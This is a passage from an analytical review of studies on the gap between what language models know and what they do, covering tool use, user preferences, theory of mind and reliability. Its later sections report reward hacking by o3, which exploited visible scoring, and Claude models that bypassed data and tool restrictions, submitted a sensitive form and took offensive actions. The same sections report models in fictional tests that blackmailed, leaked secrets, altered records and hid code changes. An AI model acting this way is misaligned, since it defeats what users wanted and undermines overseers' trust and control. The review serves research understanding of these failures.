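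The researchers then tried to correct the missed hazards by changing the models' internal activity. They also used Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computations through 33,732 named medical concepts that people can adjust. On the doctor's cases, Steerling-8B initially caught 47 hazards and missed 85.

| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B: switch off concepts linked to the hazard | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
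| Steerling-8B: switch off random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: set 20 features linked to hazards to the level typical of caught hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: push activity towards the average for caught hazards, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: the same push, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: push in a random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: push in a random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

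Adjusting Steerling's hazard concepts did no better than adjusting random ones, perhaps because almost all of its concepts were close to inactive. Changing Qwen's features altered no results. A similar push at a neighbouring layer of Qwen corrected as many cases as it lost at strength 1, and corrected 16 and lost 5 at strength 5. Only the strong pushes gave a net improvement, and the best of them left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. The researchers had no random push at strength 10 to compare it with. The table also leaves out false alarms on benign cases, which a strong push could increase.

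These results are discouraging for attempts to repair a model's answers by editing its activity, but they are weaker evidence about whether Qwen uses its information about hazards. This is because the most successful push followed the difference between caught and missed hazards, which only partly matches the difference between hazardous and benign cases (the cosine similarity is 0.50, where 1 means the same direction). A hospital could also use the information without changing the model by running the probe as a separate alarm, as Basu and colleagues suggest.

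### Deciding when to use a calculator

A model that can use tools has to decide when it needs one. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines this need separately for each model. A model needs a calculator for a problem if it gets the answer wrong at least once in ten attempts without one. Cheng and colleagues tested four models with three to eight billion parameters on 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator available and 817 factual questions with a search tool. The models made the wrong decision about using the tool on 26.5–54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8–41.8% of the factual questions.

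Some of these decisions were harmless. Qwen3-8B made 1,666 wrong decisions in arithmetic, and in 1,526 of them it used a calculator it didn't need. A person who checks an easy sum on a calculator isn't necessarily failing to act on what they know. Llama 3.2 3B, however, answered without a calculator when it needed one on 39% of all the problems.

A probe could often detect from a model's internal activity whether the model needed a tool. Cheng and colleagues compared actual need, the probe's reading and the model's action, and concluded that most errors arose between the reading and the action. They then forced two models to follow the probe on questions the probe hadn't been trained on. This greatly reduced the errors, but a useful baseline is a model that never uses the tool, whose error rate equals the share of questions that need it.

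| Model and questions | Wrong decisions: model's own choice | Never using the tool | Following the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 14.4% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual | 30.5% | 26.3% | 19.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 40.6% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual | 28.7% | 27.9% | 15.9% |

The "never" column covers all the questions, while the other two cover only the held-out ones. For Qwen3-8B's arithmetic, banning calculators would have achieved most of the improvement without using any information from inside the model. The probe was much more useful for Llama's arithmetic, where it reduced errors from 37.8% to 14.8%, while a ban would have slightly increased them. On the factual questions, the probe was wrong 16–20% of the time, so much of the problem there seems to be missing information rather than a failure to act on it.

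The probe may also have detected something simpler than the model's estimate of its own ability. Longer calculations are harder, and their length is visible in the problem. The probe worked less well on factual questions, where, as Cheng and colleagues point out, the wording gives little sign of the difficulty. When the researchers asked the models directly whether they needed a tool, the correlation between the answers and actual need ranged from −0.04 to 0.23, where 1 would be perfect. Llama 3.1 8B answered no to every factual question. If a model can't reliably report or act on information that a probe can read, it seems a stretch to say that the model knows it needs a tool.

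The study also compared two directions in a model's activity, one that indicates whether the model needs a tool and one that indicates whether it calls one. At the point where the model chooses its next token, the two were nearly perpendicular, including in a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. This suggests that one has little direct effect on the other there. But most pairs of directions in a network with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and the two could still be connected at an earlier layer.

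When Cheng and colleagues pushed the models' activity along the calling direction, they reversed 66–100% of the wrong decisions, so models do use that information. If a push along the need direction changed how often a model called the tool, that would be evidence that the model uses that information too. Cheng and colleagues argue that this test would be meaningless because no output faithfully shows a model's internal assessment, but a change in tool calls would be informative even without such an output.

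In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in six models and 18 kinds of task. Probes predicted which tasks a model would fail without tools, with an AUROC of 89–96%. When told to use tools sparingly, the models also skipped calls they needed. For one Qwen3 model, each skipped call lowered accuracy about 2.5 times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones.

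Sun and colleagues used the probe to choose the first sentence of the model's response, either "I can solve this directly without using a tool" or a statement that it needed a tool. This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. Like the sentences added to the maze model's thinking, the method worked by changing the text that the model continues, and here the information became useful once a program had put it into words.

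### Explaining a procedure and carrying it out

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, begins with a much simpler failure. Asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 chose 9.11. Asked how to compare decimals, it explained the method correctly and even got the same comparison right as its example. GPT-4o also made the mistake and explained the method. This resembles the models that defined a rhyme scheme correctly and then broke it, but Zhang offers an explanation based on how language models work. It has three parts:

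1. **Mixed meanings.** A token's representation averages over everything the token means in the training text, and "9.11" can be a date or a software version as well as a number. LLaMA2-7B-chat continued "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", and "9.9 is a" with words such as "number" and "decimal".
2. **Stored patterns.** A single pass through the network can't carry out exact arithmetic, so training fills the network with patterns that link common calculations to their results.
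3. **Separate learning.** Training treats an explanation of multiplication and a worked multiplication as two texts to predict. Nothing makes the model use the first to produce the second.

The evidence for separate learning comes from 250 arithmetic problems. Zhang wrote each one as an explanation of the method, as an equation and as a sentence containing the result. In LLaMA2's activity, the explanations clustered separately from the other two forms. But explanations also differ from equations in length, vocabulary and style, so most networks that process text would probably separate them. The separate clusters also don't rule out information passing between them.

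Part of the argument for stored patterns is wrong. Multiplication is in TC⁰, a class of fixed-depth circuits that limits what this kind of network can compute in one pass, so the limit doesn't rule it out. Zhang mistakenly places it outside that class. Zhang is right that these layers compute piecewise linear functions, which can't equal x × y for all real numbers, but such a function can still give the exact product for every pair in a finite set of whole numbers. Ordinary training may well lead to stored patterns, but it doesn't follow that the network could never learn a general method.

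Zhang's account is more convincing for a model that has to answer at once. A model that can think first can multiply 23 by 17 by writing 23 × 10 = 230 and 23 × 7 = 161, then adding them to get 391. Zhang accepts that such steps extend what a network can compute, but calls them a workaround and leaves thinking and tools out of the analysis. Current models can use both, so the account is weak evidence of how well they carry out procedures in practice.

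Difficulty with long procedures also explains little of Gemma2's failures in the button game. Gemma2 usually did the long part of the procedure well enough to identify the right button, but then failed to press it, which was the short last step. The difficulty could explain more of the bad moves in the maze, where choosing the best direction requires planning a route to the key, the door and the goal.

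### What thinking, scale and training change

Thinking narrows some of these gaps. In games with ten buttons, Schmied and colleagues' three Gemma2 models tried about 25% of the buttons without thinking, but with it the smallest model tried 40% and the two larger ones 65%. In the maze, gpt-oss-20b's moves also fitted its estimated beliefs better after thinking. But Sun and colleagues found that telling Llama 3.3 70B to reason, before acting, about whether it needed a tool lowered its accuracy from 83.1% to 47.9%. The extra reasoning created a new gap between knowing and doing, because the model often wrote that it would call a tool and then didn't produce a valid call.

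Larger models make some mistakes less often than smaller ones, but not others. When a game's history contained many repetitions of one button, Gemma2 2B pressed that button again 96% of the time even though a better one was available, while Gemma2 27B did so 14% of the time. Yet the 27B model tried no more of the ten buttons than the 9B model did. In Cheng and colleagues' arithmetic problems, the larger Llama model made fewer wrong decisions about the calculator than the smaller one (38.5% versus 54.0%), but the larger Qwen model made more (41.7% versus 26.5%). All these models are small or fairly old, so the rates are poor estimates for the leading models of late 2026.

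The most promising explanation for Gemma2's behavior in the button game is that training never rewarded it for acting on the rule. Predicting text teaches a model what people tend to write next, and people often state good advice and then ignore it. If Gemma2 has the necessary ability and lacked only the reward, training that rewards the right action should help.

Fine-tuning on 32,000 games played by UCB brought Gemma2's results close to UCB's own, whether or not the examples included the calculations. Schmied and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, with the model generating its own thinking and the payouts serving as rewards. This increased the share of buttons that Gemma2 2B tried by 12 percentage points. Adding a bonus point for each new button raised the share from 50% to 70%, so the choice of reward mattered a great deal. When its thinking could be twice as long during training,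 Gemma2 2B played as well as the trained nine-billion-parameter model.

Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they give no figure for the gap after training. They measured the gap in the 27-billion-parameter model and trained only the two smaller ones. Their evidence is that the trained models explored more and earned more reward, as one would expect if the gap had narrowed. But a model could also learn to press new buttons without getting better at following a rule it has written down.

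*PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to small models that answer questions about scientific papers. Such a model may correctly conclude that the answer is in another section of the paper and then repeat the same search. Wang and colleagues had their models draft a plan first, then used reinforcement learning to reward both the plan and the final answer. This improved accuracy over a standard reinforcement learning method by 0.5% for the smaller model and 1.7% for the larger one. A score that also rewards taking fewer steps rose by 4.9% and 3.5%. The main benefit was therefore less wasted searching, but neither score directly measures how faithfully the models followed their plans.

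All of this training depends on a reward that a program can calculate, such as a payout or a match with a known answer. A program that can judge whether an explanation of a tax letter suits an elderly parent is much harder to write, so this training is harder to apply there, even if the model can describe a suitable explanation well.

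## Do models do what they know the user wants?

To explain a letter well to someone, a model has to know something about that person and use it. Suppose a user mentions that their mother is too deaf to use the phone, and several messages later asks what the mother should do about a letter from the tax office. The model may be able to repeat that she is deaf if asked, and still answer that she should call the helpline.

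### Preferences that a model has read but doesn't apply

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, a benchmark that measures mistakes of this kind. The researchers wrote 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later question, such as a dislike of jazz and a request for things to do in New Orleans. They chose questions for which a generic answer would probably go against the preference. Each preference came in three forms: a direct statement, a choice between options, and a passing remark in a longer conversation. The researchers inserted unrelated exchanges from real conversations between the preference and the question. Another model graded the answers. The researchers checked a sample of 200 and found an error rate of 5% in the grading.

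When users had stated the preference directly and almost nothing came between it and the question, the models respected it about 80% of the time. After five exchanges the figure was below 30%, and after ten it was below 10% for most models. An ordinary user would see far fewer violations, because the generic answer to most questions doesn't conflict with anything the user said earlier.

The researchers then added one sentence reminding the model to consider the user's earlier preference, without restating it. The table gives the share of restaurant recommendations that respected the preference.

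| Model | 10 exchanges | 10, with reminder | 300 exchanges | 300, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

After ten exchanges, Gemini needed only a cue that the preference mattered to write an answer that fitted it, so it could clearly find the preference. After 300 exchanges, the cue did not help Gemini or Claude, so they may no longer have been able to find the preference at all. A model can therefore give the same wrong answer because it fails to use information or because it fails to retrieve it.

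Models also recognised suitable answers more often than they wrote them. About ten exchanges after the preference appeared, and with no reminder, six models picked the one option out of four that fitted it 42–74% of the time. Part of this advantage comes from the multiple-choice format, because guessing would be right 25% of the time and the options hint at what the preference might have been.

Zhao and colleagues sorted the mistakes by whether the answer mentioned the preference. Without help, most of the bad answers did not mention it. With a reminder or similar help, models began to make a different mistake, correctly acknowledging the preference and then recommending something that violated it. Only this second kind of mistake clearly shows that a model represented the preference but failed to act on it. The help also led models to invent preferences sometimes, and Claude 3 Sonnet often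 declined to answer on the grounds that it lacked the context.

The best evidence that the ability was already there comes from fine-tuning. The researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, mostly on answers it had written with the reminder, so that it would give such answers without the reminder. On topics absent from the training, this worked better than every other method they had tried, including a search tool that put the relevant exchanges back into the prompt. Training on conversations with up to ten exchanges in between also helped in conversations with 70.

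### Knowing what someone believes

A good explanation also depends on what the reader knows. A model might correctly infer that an elderly parent has never heard of a "tax code" and still use the term without explaining it.

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested whether models use what they infer about other people's knowledge. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe, want and know *theory of mind*. Each of the 1,147 stories in the test has two sentences. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions, each with two possible answers:

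- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable?

She can't see through the can, so she will pay, and paying is reasonable. Three people checked every story, and the researchers kept only those that all three judged valid. A March 2026 version of the study includes GPT-5.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
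|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so a score of 10% means that Llama was consistently making the same mistake. It presumably judged Mary as if she knew what the reader knows about the crisps. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5 predicted behaviour exactly as well as Claude 3 Opus, which is from early 2024, and worse than o1-preview.

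The judgement question is less clear than the other two. "Was that reasonable?" could mean "Was it a sensible choice given what she knew?" or "Is it a good idea to buy mouldy crisps?", and a model that answers no may have taken it the second way. The behaviour question doesn't have this ambiguity, and GPT-5's gap on it is still more than 30 points.

When Gu and colleagues added a general instruction to consider everyone's mental state, no score changed by more than seven points. The table shows the results of two other kinds of help, putting the model's own answer about awareness into the prompt and telling the model to think step by step.

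| Model | Behaviour: no help | Own answer | Step by step | Judgement: no help | Own answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.5% | 82.8% | 62.8% | 15.3% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58.2% | 89.5% | 57.2% | 10.0% | 25.8% | 35.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.0% | 96.9% | 77.2% | 24.9% | 84.1% | 39.4% |

Reasoning helped less with behaviour because it was often about the wrong things. In one story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and a neighbour sees her. GPT-4o reasoned at length that the neighbour would want to stay safe and would alert animal control. Its reasoning never covered how the neighbour could know about the snake, though it would very probably have answered that question correctly if asked.

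### Predicting people and adapting to them

Every question in SimpleToM is about a character in a story, but a model that helps a user also has to change its own behaviour. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others think or do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. A person who notices that an opponent in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock will predict rock (literal) and play paper (functional). The researchers found that a model playing simple games with very simple partners could predict well but adapt poorly, or the reverse.

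By this distinction, even the question about whether Mary will pay tests literal ability, because the answer is a prediction. SimpleToM therefore shows that a model can fail to use one prediction when making another. PrefEval comes closer to testing functional ability, since the model has to write an answer that suits the user.

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar failure in a game where two players want to meet but prefer different events. GPT-4 could say that taking turns was the solution, but it didn't take turns when it played. The book gives three possible explanations for such gaps:

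1. The model lacks the ability.
2. It has the ability but doesn't use it unless something prompts it to.
3. It represents the relevant facts, but they aren't connected to the part of the network that selects actions.

The second explanation fits Gemini's results in PrefEval after ten exchanges and Claude's in SimpleToM, because a short reminder was enough. It fits Llama less well. Even when shown its own correct answer about awareness, Llama got about three-quarters of the judgements wrong, so it either misread the question or couldn't work out what followed from the answer.

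The book suggests that models may use their knowledge of other minds only when the situation looks like a test of it. Some evidence for this comes from stories that resemble the classic test, in which someone moves an object while its owner is away. Models may conclude that a character in such a story has a false belief even when the story makes clear that the belief is true. A request for help with a tax letter doesn't look like a psychology test, so it may not prompt the model to consider what the parent knows.

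Evidence for or against the third explanation is harder to find. Researchers have read story characters' beliefs from the activity of two small models, and changing that activity changed the models' answers to direct questions about beliefs. The book says a decisive experiment would instead alter the represented beliefs while a model plays a cooperative game that never mentions them. Its authors know of no such experiment.

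A model carrying out a task can also ask the user what they want when it is unsure. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) cites coding tests in which models rarely asked for clarification of vague instructions and confidently went ahead instead. The models may have failed to detect that the instructions were vague, or they may have detected it and still not asked.

### Stated values and chosen actions

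In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared the values that models report with those that guide their choices. They turned 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit into 15,000 questions, each with four possible actions that expressed different values, such as security, tradition or benevolence. Ten models and 55 people chose actions and filled in a standard questionnaire about their values. Of the people, 47 passed the attention checks.

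The correlation between professed and enacted values was about 0.3 for the models and 0.4 for the people, which Huang and colleagues call a knowledge-action gap in both. But each correlation covers only ten values, and with so few it would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Both figures are therefore too uncertain to establish much, and the difference between them means very little.

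A low correlation could also arise simply because the questionnaire is about what matters to the respondent, while the Reddit questions are about what someone else should do. A person who loves adventure can sensibly advise a stranger to keep some savings. All ten models made almost identical choices, and their average had a correlation of 0.99 with the average person's, perhaps because some actions were better advice than others. If so, the choices are weak evidence of anyone's values.

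A second experiment is more directly relevant to what models do when they know what a user wants. The researchers named a value and asked four models to pick the action that best expressed it. The models chose correctly 88.7% of the time on average. The researchers then told the models to answer as a person who strongly holds that value. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell the most, by 3.9 points on average and by 6.6 points when the value was achievement.

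Huang and colleagues treat this fall as further evidence of a gap, but it is small, and a person who values achievement wouldn't choose the most ambitious option in every situation. They also report falls of up to 10% on questions that a model answered correctly under the first instruction. Selecting those questions exaggerates the fall because it leaves out every case where the second instruction could have improved the answer. On the whole, this experiment supports the inference, because models that could identify what a value called for usually chose it when asked to hold that value.

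### Doing what the user doesn't want

The models in the cases so far had no obvious reason to ignore the user's wishes. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes cases in which models did have a reason. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. OpenAI's o3 did this in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work. The rate was below 1% on a broader set of tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that o3 could see exactly how the research tasks were scored.

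After one such attempt, METR asked o3 ten times whether its approach had followed the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. Many of the failures in PrefEval were oversights that a reminder was enough to fix. It is much harder to describe o3's behaviour as an oversight, because the score it was pursuing was visible to it and it could say what was wrong with its method.

The ten answers are still weaker evidence than they look. As with the models that judged wrong instructions for repairing programs, o3 would also have to answer yes about honest solutions to show that it can tell them from dishonest ones. It also may not have considered the problem during the task, and noticed it only when asked.

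Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes more recent cases in which Claude got around restrictions on data and tools, exploited a basic software flaw, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world effects. They show that Claude could identify a restriction well enough to get around it, but they don't by themselves show that it understood the restriction as something a person wanted, since a limit on a tool can look much like a fault in the tool.

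In some more serious incidents, Claude models took offensive actions against real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a follow-up experiment that comes closer to separating what a model knows from what it does. Anthropic edited the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm but still took offensive actions.

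One could reply that the model may still have thought a simulation more likely. Anthropic also points out that the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises they had been given, and that in some cases they tried to stop the task. They seem to have put solving the exercise ahead of avoiding harm to anyone outside it, although the user wanted both. A model asked which of these matters more would probably answer correctly, so the models recognised the user's wish to avoid harm but gave it too little weight.

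### Is it trying?

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed that an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, even if it is wrong about what that is. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes its employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges. The assistant is mistaken but still aligned by this definition. Under the Codex definition, by contrast, a model is misaligned only if it can tell what the user wants.

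Christiano thinks that teaching an assistant more about its employer makes it more useful but no more aligned. On this view, many of the failures in PrefEval would be failures of competence, because the models did better once something drew their attention to the preference. o3's reward hacking looks more like a failure of motive. A reminder could roughly distinguish the two, since it should help a model that has overlooked a wish much more than one pursuing something else.

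Christiano called the definition "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear what it means for a machine to try. Critics worried that it moves important problems out of alignment and into competence. For example, an AI that tries to help but badly misunderstands people's values could do great damage. Christiano agreed that a definition shouldn't settle which problems deserve priority, but still thought it useful to discuss alignment and competence separately.

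### Barnett's argument, and the replies

Many early discussions of AI risk used stories about machines that take a wish too literally. In a 2007 story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone asks a machine to get their mother out of a burning building, and it does so by blowing up the building. The story illustrates how much people leave unsaid when they make a wish, and how hard it would be to write all of it down for a machine.

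Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that language models had largely removed this difficulty. GPT-4 can correctly identify that the user wants the mother alive. It can judge a wide range of outcomes about as sensibly as most people, and anyone can read and check its judgements. Barnett claimed that earlier writers had expected it to be very hard to build something that people could consult and that reflected human values this well, and that it had turned out to be easier than they thought. He argued that anyone whose pessimism rested partly on that difficulty should therefore have become more optimistic. He did not claim that alignment was solved, or that those writers had expected intelligent machines to be ignorant of human values.

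Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger and others replied that they had always expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to understand what people want. The difficulty, they said, was getting the machine to aim for it. Bensinger had summarised this problem in the title of a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. They said the story about the burning building was meant to show that all the hidden complexity of a wish would have to be part of the machine's goals.

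Knowledge is probably easier to instil than motives. Training corrects a model when it predicts human text badly, whatever its goal, so its knowledge of people steadily improves. But a model that behaves well in order to get a high score may receive the same rewards as one that behaves well in order to help, and training can't correct a difference in motive that never shows up in the behaviour it rewards.

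Barnett's best answer is that a model that judges answers well can help train a model to write them. The training that helped in the slot-machine study used payouts as rewards. A tax explanation for an elderly parent has no payout, but a language model that knows what the parent needs can supply the reward by grading it. PrefEval is a small example of such knowledge becoming behaviour, in which Mistral 7B improved by training on answers it had written when reminded of what the user wanted.

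The critics can answer that such a model learns to produce whatever the judge rates highly. The judge may be excellent on ordinary explanations and still misjudge others, and training will teach the model to exploit those errors if that is easier than doing the job. o3 found ways to raise its scores that it could recognise as contrary to the user's wishes.

Both sides of the dispute have a point. A model's knowledge of what users want is useful because developers can use it to find bad outputs and train against them. But o3's answers to METR are good evidence that a model can know what users want and still do something else, so we can't infer the behavior directly from the knowledge. The dispute is also partly about what people meant in essays from a decade or more earlier, but that matters less here.

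### Training that carries over

Training might connect a model's knowledge to its conduct if the knowledge doesn't guide the conduct automatically. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The training examples were about what a user should do, but the models' own behaviour also changed. Misbehaviour fell to about zero on one test that put the model itself in fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the constitution in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why.

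The researchers also trained models directly on cases that resembled the test. This improved their scores on the test but not on separate audits of their behaviour, so a low rate of misbehaviour on a single test could just mean that a model has learned how to answer that kind of question. Training on advice can't have worked in quite that way, since advising a user looks very different from being in trouble oneself. The most natural explanation is that it strengthened some general connection between judging what is right and doing it. But the figure of about zero comes from one set of fictional situations, and a model may behave differently when it has real work to finish.

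Some evidence suggests that failures continue elsewhere. Earlier tests put models in charge of a fictional company's email and gave them goals that conflicted with the company's plans. Models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets, although *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that they scored well on ordinary tests of moral judgement. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but in the same account it presents new case studies in which models altered records, hid a change to some code or mislabelled a transcript. These cases show that progress on the older tests isn't enough to rule out such behaviour, but they were chosen to illustrate possible dangers, so they don't show how common it is.

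Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, was less hopeful about training in general, saying that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This doesn't contradict Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some kinds of training carry over to very different situations. The results from May included an example of narrow training as well as examples of broader success.

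The difference would matter to a developer who learns that a model keeps telling deaf people to phone the tax office. Training it on many conversations with deaf users would probably stop that mistake, but the same model might still tell a blind user to read the leaflet enclosed with a letter.

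## Does success under the best prompt predict dependable behaviour?

Suppose a model gives an excellent answer to a carefully written question about a deaf parent and a tax letter. Most people who need that answer will ask less carefully. They may mention the deafness late or not at all, and they will probably act on the first reply. The third claim in the inference is that the excellent answer shows what these people can expect.

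To make the claim precise, let s(q) be the probability that a model succeeds at a task when the prompt is q, and let w(q) be the share of users who write q. Leaving fine-tuning aside:

- **Capability** is the highest value of s(q) over all prompts.
- **Average success in use** is the sum of w(q) × s(q) over all prompts.

Capability is an upper limit on users' average success, because an average can't exceed the maximum, but it gives no lower limit. GPT-3 sorted five numbers correctly 76% of the time when the request looked like Python code and 28% of the time when it was in plain English. If 5% of users had used the Python format and the rest had written plain English, they would have got a correct list about 30% of the time overall. Further tests of the Python prompt could not have revealed this rate, because it depends on what people type.

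Reliability also includes what happens when someone makes the same request again.

### Two models that are right 90% of the time

Two models could both solve 90% of a set of tasks on average. Model A might always solve the same 90% of the tasks and never solve the rest, while Model B might solve each task 90% of the time, failing at random. *Pass^k* is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks, whereas pass@k requires only one success.

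| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| At least one of eight attempts succeeds (pass@8) | 0.90 | almost 1 |
| All eight attempts succeed (pass^8) | 0.90 | 0.43 |

Model B's 0.43 is 0.9⁸. To estimate pass^k from real data, researchers can run n attempts at each task, count the c successes, and calculate

**pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)**

where C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k things from n. If eight of ten attempts succeed, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only successes, so pass^3 is 47%.

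Model B is better for someone who can check the answers, because another attempt will usually fix a failure. Someone who can't check may prefer Model A, since it always fails on the same tasks and people can learn to avoid them. For example, a user who wants a tax letter explained usually can't tell whether the explanation is the one in ten that is wrong.

The two models are the extreme cases. If attempts are independent and average success is a, pass^k lies between aᵏ and a. The chance of eight successes in a row can therefore be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.90 when the average is 90%, but only from 0.92 to 0.99 when it is 99%. This is a good argument for the inference, because a model with a high enough average must also be consistent, but the average has to come from the prompts that people will use.

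Real models fall somewhere in between. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, so GPT-5 might fail some of the tasks it "always" solved if they were run more often. A model with an 80% chance of solving a task would pass all six runs about a quarter of the time.

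### Giving the instructions a piece at a time

People often leave details out of a request and add them later. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how this affects 15 models. They took 90 to 120 complete instructions for each of six kinds of task, such as writing Python functions or database queries, and split each instruction into pieces.

One instruction was a school mathematics problem about how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give his speed, the target of 60 and the melting rate. A model that answers before the melting rate is given will answer three hours, but the correct answer is five.

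GPT-4o mini played the user and revealed at most one piece in each message. The models could attempt an answer at any point, and a conversation counted as a success if any attempt was correct. The models therefore often had several chances, but their average score still fell from 90% with the complete instruction to 65%. (The paper also reports average drops of 35% and 39%. A fall from 90 to 65 is a drop of 28%, so these figures presumably average the drops in some other way.)

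As a control, Laban and Hayashi listed all the pieces in a single message. The models did nearly as well with the list as with the original instruction, so the new wording explains little of the loss.

They then divided the loss into two parts. *Aptitude* is a model's score in its best conversations, and *unreliability* is the difference between its best and worst conversations about the same instruction. Aptitude fell by only 16%, but unreliability more than doubled, to about 50 percentage points. So the models could usually still do the tasks, but their success depended heavily on how the conversation went. Laban and Hayashi found that models tended to guess the missing details, propose a full solution too early and then rely on it too much when new information arrived.

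The simulated user was more helpful than many real ones because it always supplied all the necessary information in the end, so Laban and Hayashi expect the loss to be larger in real conversations. However, the best models they tested date from early 2025, and the models recovered part of the loss when a program repeated all the information in a final message. A user can do the same by starting a new conversation and putting everything into the first message.

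### Two years of models, tested for reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested whether newer models have become more dependable as well as more capable. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined 12 measures. They applied the measures to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the latest including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents, using tools to carry out tasks in several steps.

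| Dimension | What the measures cover | Results for recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome, use the same actions in the same order and cost about the same | Outcomes still vary a lot |
| Robustness | Whether success survives faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models cope well with the first two, with modest improvement on rewording |
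| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate and separates successes from failures | Confidence matches success better, but separates the two no better on one of the two tests |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the harm is | Fewer violations |

One test had 165 general research tasks, and the other had 26 customer service tasks for an airline. The researchers ran each task five times and had GPT-4o write five rewordings of every instruction. They conclude that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of progress, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on the research tasks.

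The two parts of predictability are easy to confuse. If Model B assigns 90% confidence to every answer, its confidence matches its success rate but doesn't help a user decide which answers to check, because its wrong answers get the same confidence as its right ones.

The measure of consistent outcomes needs some care. For a task that the model solves with probability p, it is

**consistency = (2p − 1)²**

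averaged over the tasks. Model A scores 1 and Model B scores 0.64. A model that always fails also scores 1, because the researchers wanted to measure consistency separately from success. An agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it 90% of the time therefore falls from 1 to 0.64, although almost any user would prefer the second agent.

This may explain part of the trend. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggested that larger models vary because they can solve a task in more ways. Some of the smaller models' consistency could be consistent failure. The overall reliability score includes consistency, so it probably understates how much better the newer models are for users.

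The results on rewording don't have this problem, since they compare a model's success on reworded instructions with its success on the originals. They are more relevant to the third claim, and they show that many models still do worse when only the wording changes. The test is also fairly easy, because the rewordings kept all the information, while real users leave things out and sometimes include mistakes, like the wrong instructions that misled the code models.

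### Medical advice for members of the public

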